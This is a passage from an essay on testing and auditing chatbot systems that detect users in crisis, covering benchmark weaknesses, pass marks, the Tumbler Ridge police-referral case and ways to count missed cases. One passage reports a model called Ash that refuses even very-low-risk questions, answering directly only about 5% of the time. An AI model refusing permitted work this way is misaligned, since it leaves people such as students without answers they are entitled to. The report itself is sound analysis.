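Experts don't always agree on the right answer. In the JMIR study, when one expert classed a message as an anxiety crisis, about half the time another classed it as no crisis. DistressBench's clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, giving the same verdict on only 75% of those criteria. Their instructions didn't say whether the reply had to mention the danger or could just act on it. VERA-MH's raters agreed more, but they had trained together and all worked for the same company.

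None of these tests followed a user past the chatbot's reply. They therefore count giving a helpline number as a success whether the user gets through, finds the line busy or closes the app. In the invented results at the start of this section, such a test would have counted 130 successful handoffs, twice the number of people who reached someone.

Scoring replies against a checklist also favours long ones. Muse Spark 1.2 typically replied in 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space. But someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and a checklist is unlikely to measure that.

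The tests also contain too few harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones. Every conversation in DistressBench involves some form of distress, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms among people who are fine. VERA-MH penalizes a chatbot for seeing a risk where there is none, but its ten invented users can't provide many harmless cases. The JMIR study has plenty of harmless messages, but it rates each reply as a whole instead of counting needless referrals.

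Without low-risk cases, a test can miss excessive caution, as Ash's results show. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate. Ash gave a direct answer about 5% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. Ash's caution looks like a strength on the dangerous questions in the same test, but it would make Ash useless to a student writing an essay. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) also argues that most tests concentrate on emergencies and neglect ordinary conversations about mental health.

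### A test plan

The team should set the pass marks before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves. The company behind the invented chatbot might choose these:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | 360 of 400 dangerous conversations, and at least 80 of 100 for each kind of danger |
| Deciding to hand over | 95% of recognised cases |
| Naming the right recipient | 95% of handoffs, with no number for the wrong country |
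| Completing the transfer | 90% of test calls reach a counsellor within five minutes |
| Leaving harmless cases alone | Alerts in at most 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of difficult harmless ones |

The limit on false alarms should depend on how many the company has the staff to review. The chatbot needs 145 reviewers at a false-alarm rate of 1% and would need about 284 at 2%.

The 400 dangerous conversations could include 100 each about suicide plans, self-harm, an overdose already under way, and threats to other people. Smaller groups would give imprecise estimates. If a system recognised 18 of 20 cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Within each group, some users should state the danger openly and others only hint at it. At least a third of the conversations should start harmlessly and become dangerous after 20 or more messages.

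The test set should pair each dangerous conversation with a harmless one that uses similar words. "I'm ending it tonight" could refer to suicide or a breakup, and a question about a fatal dose could come from someone in danger or a crime novelist. A detector that flags both conversations in most pairs probably relies on the wording and not the context.

The team also needs about 10,000 ordinary harmless conversations, which should set off fewer false alarms than the difficult ones. With a smaller sample, the team could miss a serious problem. A detector that raised no false alarms in 300 conversations could still have a false alarm rate of 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 false alarms a day.

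The team should repeat the test in every language the chatbot supports, using messages written by native speakers instead of machine translations. It should also run the test from each country where the chatbot is available and check that every phone number the chatbot gives is correct and working.

Three clinicians should label each difficult conversation before they see the system's decision. They should say whether the person is in danger, how soon someone needs to act, and who that should be. If they disagree, the team should keep the conversation and report it separately, because a missed case is a clearer mistake when all three clinicians agree on it.

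Staff can test the transfer by posing as users and following each handoff to the end, including at 3 a.m. and on weekends. The company should arrange these tests with the crisis line first, so that no test call keeps a real caller waiting.

In the last stage, the detector runs on live conversations and records its alerts without automatically sending them to anyone. The chatbot's existing safeguards stay on. Over a week, reviewers could read a random sample of 1,000 alerts, about 143 a day, each within minutes of the alert. If 43 were real, the sample's precision would match the 4.3% the company expected, and the true precision would probably be between 3.2% and 5.7%. A much lower figure would mean that the test conversations were too easy or that danger was rarer than the company had assumed.

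Reviewers who find someone in imminent danger during the trial should act at once, even though this interferes with the trial. The other alerts will include several hundred people in danger each day whom nobody contacts. These people would not have been handed to a responder without the trial either, but the company should end the trial as soon as it has enough data.

If the system fails a pass mark, the team should change the system rather than lower the mark. They should retest it on conversations the developers haven't seen, since the developers could otherwise fix only the cases that failed. Scale AI keeps half of DistressBench private for a similar reason. The team should also retest after changing the model version, threshold or crisis-line partner, even if the old system passed.

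## Finding the cases that were missed

A system that passes its tests will still miss people once it is running, and the company will learn about few of them. The best-documented miss by an AI company became known only after eight people had died, and the detector was not at fault.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Human reviewers then examined the account, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Standard, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the company's leaders decided the case fell short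 of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, by then 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The company has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, admitted in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it found the second account only after her name became public.

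The detector therefore flagged the case and human reviewers saw it, but it was not referred. The word "imminent" was probably a large part of the reason. A crisis counsellor deciding whether to send an ambulance tonight needs to know whether the danger is immediate. But someone planning an attack may be months away from it, and an early report gives the police more time to make inquiries.

The ban dealt with the misuse of ChatGPT but not the danger to other people. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it shuts down their child's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This gives OpenAI someone to alert other than the police, but only in families that have linked their accounts.

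### New criteria and a lawsuit

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. She also wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI still reserves police referrals for a risk that is imminent and credible, but a user no longer has to reveal as much before reviewers can reach that conclusion.

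OpenAI began this work several months before the letter of 26 February, so it may have loosened some of the criteria before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether anyone reviewed the cases that the company had turned down under the old criteria, though an account that a dozen people had argued about would have been easy to find. Any company that loosens its criteria should review the cases it turned down earlier.

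British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. The province argues in its filing that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these claims, and nobody knows what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

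By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting and had asked a judge to dismiss them all. The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

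Outsiders will soon be able to read much of what the reviewers read. On 3 December the judge ordered the chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Hindsight will make the warning signs look clearer than they did in June 2025. A fairer test would be to mix the logs with those of similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody, and ask experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes which accounts they would refer.

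### What 200 police referrals show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many conversations they came from.

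Without such figures, the count fits almost any level of performance. Here are two invented companies that each make 200 referrals:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to the police | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals where the danger was real | 150 | 10 |
| Users who were a real danger to others | 200 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 75% | 5% |
| Share of dangerous users referred | 75% | 1% |

Company B sends the police to 190 harmless people and misses 990 dangerous ones. If reaching one dangerous person is worth five needless visits, as in the earlier example, its referrals do more harm than good. A rise in the number of referrals would be just as hard to interpret, because it could happen if more users were dangerous, the criteria were looser, or the service had grown.

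OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and barred from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

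The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for things he would never have done. We can't know which, because the arrest prevented anyone from finding out what he would have done. The lawyer's objection is easier to address. A message can look very different beside the reply that prompted it, so the police should receive both.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed itself to particular figures. The most useful ones would be:

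- how many accounts the software flagged and how many a person reviewed
- how many referrals the police considered worth acting on, and how many turned out to be false alarms
- how many users went on to commit serious violence after the company had decided not to refer them, or had never flagged them

OpenAI can obtain the second set only by asking the police what happened, as the 988 Lifeline's centres must do after sending emergency services. The company already publishes some comparable counts, and reports that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

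### Calls for more reporting

After the shooting, the Government of British Columbia (2026) asked for Canada-wide rules with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes a good argument for such rules: almost no one but the developers can see the early signs of most AI incidents, and developers have the least incentive to report them.

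The objection to reporting more users is that people also need protection from surveillance by companies and governments. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes this conflict. To report more users, a company has to read more private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A law that punished companies for staying silent but not for mistaken reports could make this much worse. Companies would report anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort the cases, as they do with reports of child abuse images.

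A company can also invoke privacy to protect itself. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. The judge called the reference "vague" and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. A reporting law could require companies to publish the number of false referrals alongside the total. This would show people worried about surveillance how often referrals are wrong, without revealing anyone's conversations.

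### When there is nobody to tell

Sophie Rottenberg's death in February 2025 involved a different kind of failure from Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI could have called the police and chose not to. ChatGPT could suggest that Rottenberg call 988 but couldn't connect her to anyone, and it is unclear whether she called. Her parents learned about her conversations with ChatGPT only months later, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

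A more sensitive detector would not have helped her, because there was no one to receive an alert. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told Chatterjee that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk. Trusted Contact can now alert a friend, but only if the user has nominated one.

Offering live transfers to everyone would take a lot of staff. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users have conversations each week that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If one in a hundred of them accepted a transfer, counsellors would receive about 1,900 a day. At 40 minutes each, handling them would take more than 200 people.

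### Why misses are hard to count

Nobody reads the conversations that the system fails to flag, so a company usually learns of a missed case only after something terrible has happened and someone connects it to the conversation. Rottenberg's parents learned of her conversations only because her friend looked.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find missed cases because danger is so rare. The invented chatbot has 50 real cases among its 989,555 unflagged conversations. Checking a random 10,000 of them would take 833 hours, nearly a full day's work for the chatbot's 145 reviewers, and would find no real cases three times in five.

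Finding no real cases in the sample would prove very little. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* cases contains no real ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Here that is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed cases a day. The detector would then be catching only 450 of 750 real cases, so its sensitivity could be as low as 60%, not the 90% the company believes.

Finding one real case would leave the number of misses very uncertain. The best estimate would be 99 a day, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 550. Reviewers may also overlook real cases when they are this rare.

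### Better ways to find them

Reviewers will find more missed cases if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 50 missed cases are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reading a random 5,000 of those conversations would turn up about 15 missed cases, which doubles to an estimate of 30 for the whole group. The company would then know that its sensitivity is at most about 94%.

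This method gives a good minimum count of cases but no useful maximum. The other 20 cases are spread among nearly 980,000 low-scoring conversations. Reading another 5,000 of those conversations would probably turn up none of the cases, and that result would still be consistent with almost 600 cases among the low-scoring conversations. A low-scoring conversation can still involve serious danger, as in the case of the Ash user's private code.

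Planted cases get around the problem of rarity, because the company knows how many it planted. If staff posing as users hold 100 dangerous conversations on the live service and the detector flags 80, its sensitivity to such conversations is probably between 71% and 87%. Planted cases can also test the people who review what the detector flags. If OpenAI had planted an account like Van Rootselaar's, in which the user never named a date or a target, it might have discovered before anyone died that its referral criteria were too strict. But staff can plant only the kinds of danger they have thought of.

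A second detector can help estimate how many cases the first one missed, including kinds that nobody thought of. Suppose the first detector flagged 450 real cases on the invented chatbot. The second flags 300 real cases, 270 of which the first had also flagged, so the first caught 90% of the cases the second found. If the first caught the same share of all real cases, there were 500 in total and it missed 50. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

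The calculation works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two similar language models will tend to miss the same people. If the overlap were 290 of 300 for that reason, the company would estimate about 16 misses when there were 50. It would get a better estimate by pairing the detector with something very different, such as reports from people or a model that reads a user's whole history.

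People catch many incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Technical faults in a cloud service are very different from cases of suicidal users, and customers notice a fault because it stops their work. Still, a chatbot company could give relatives, counsellors and coroners an easy way to report a case, and then check whether its detector had flagged the user.

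The most direct evidence of missed cases is what later happened to users. A research body could compare a company's records with deaths, hospital admissions and violent crimes, and report only totals. Deaths alone would reveal only a fraction of the missed cases, because many people use chatbots without giving their real name and most people in danger survive. The company would also have to keep sensitive records for longer, and Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

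Near misses would add to the evidence, for example when a user survives because a flatmate comes home early. High-risk industries collect such cases routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting those that involve AI.

### Harm that builds up

Some cases go unnoticed because no single event is serious enough to trigger a rule. Gomez and colleagues studied this problem in the rules for deciding which AI incidents to report to governments. They wrote eight criteria, based partly on rules from public health and finance, and used them to classify ten incidents as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

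In one incident, people used Grok, an AI system, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Any one image might count as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. The criteria caught this case because they group incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly assess incidents one at a time and usually apply only after harm has occurred.

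A detector that scores each conversation separately has the same weakness. Suppose the odds that a user is in danger start at the base rate of 1 to 1,999, and the user has ten conversations that are each twice as likely to come from someone in danger as from someone who is fine. One such conversation raises the probability of danger only to 0.1%, below the 0.5% threshold for a counsellor. If the ten were independent evidence, together they would raise it to 34%, twice the threshold for the police. The real figure would be lower because the conversations aren't independent (a novelist might write ten dark chapters in a row), but it could easily be high enough for a counsellor. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations.

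Other harms, such as a chatbot gradually making many users more dependent on it, have no clear beginning. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend an approach that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and investigates when they exceed a set limit. If the invented chatbot's alerts jumped from 10,445 a day to 12,000, the company should find out why, even if no single alert looked unusual. It should also investigate a sudden drop, because an update may have broken the detector.

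The ten incidents are a small sample, and the same team wrote the criteria and judged the results. The team excluded the Tumbler Ridge case because it considered ChatGPT a way of detecting the danger, not a cause of the harm. A company could therefore apply the criteria correctly and still never report a failure to warn anyone. The case may be reclassified, since the plaintiffs also object to how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar.

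### When to move the threshold

A single missed case, however bad the outcome, is weak evidence that a threshold is wrong. Any threshold that keeps most users out of review will miss someone, even when the detector works as intended.

Better evidence comes from conversations that scored just below the threshold. If the threshold for involving a counsellor is 0.5%, a sample of 2,000 of these conversations should contain fewer than about ten real cases. If reviewers found 40, the company should lower the threshold or recalibrate the scores. It should also lower the threshold if handoffs turn out to do more good, or less harm, than it assumed.

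Most other misses call for a different repair:

| What the company finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Many real cases scored just below the threshold | The threshold, or the calibration of the scores |
| The case scored very low | The detector and its training data |
| Each conversation scored low, but the pattern was alarming | The unit the detector scores: the user's history instead of one conversation |
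| A reviewer dismissed a real alert | Workload, training, or the information reviewers receive |
| Reviewers were worried but the case did not meet the test for referral | The referral criteria, and who has the final say |
| The alert had nowhere to go | The choice of responders |
| A banned user came back unnoticed | The checks on new accounts, and what happens after a ban |

Tumbler Ridge belongs in the fifth and last rows, and Rottenberg's death in the sixth. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its violence detectors. Reassessing them may catch other users, but it would have made no difference to the first account because the software had already flagged it.

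After a public tragedy, a company will be tempted to lower all its thresholds at once. If that doubled the false-alarm rate on the invented chatbot, the company would need almost twice as many reviewers. Until it hired and trained them, the queue would grow, and people the detector had already flagged would wait longer for help.
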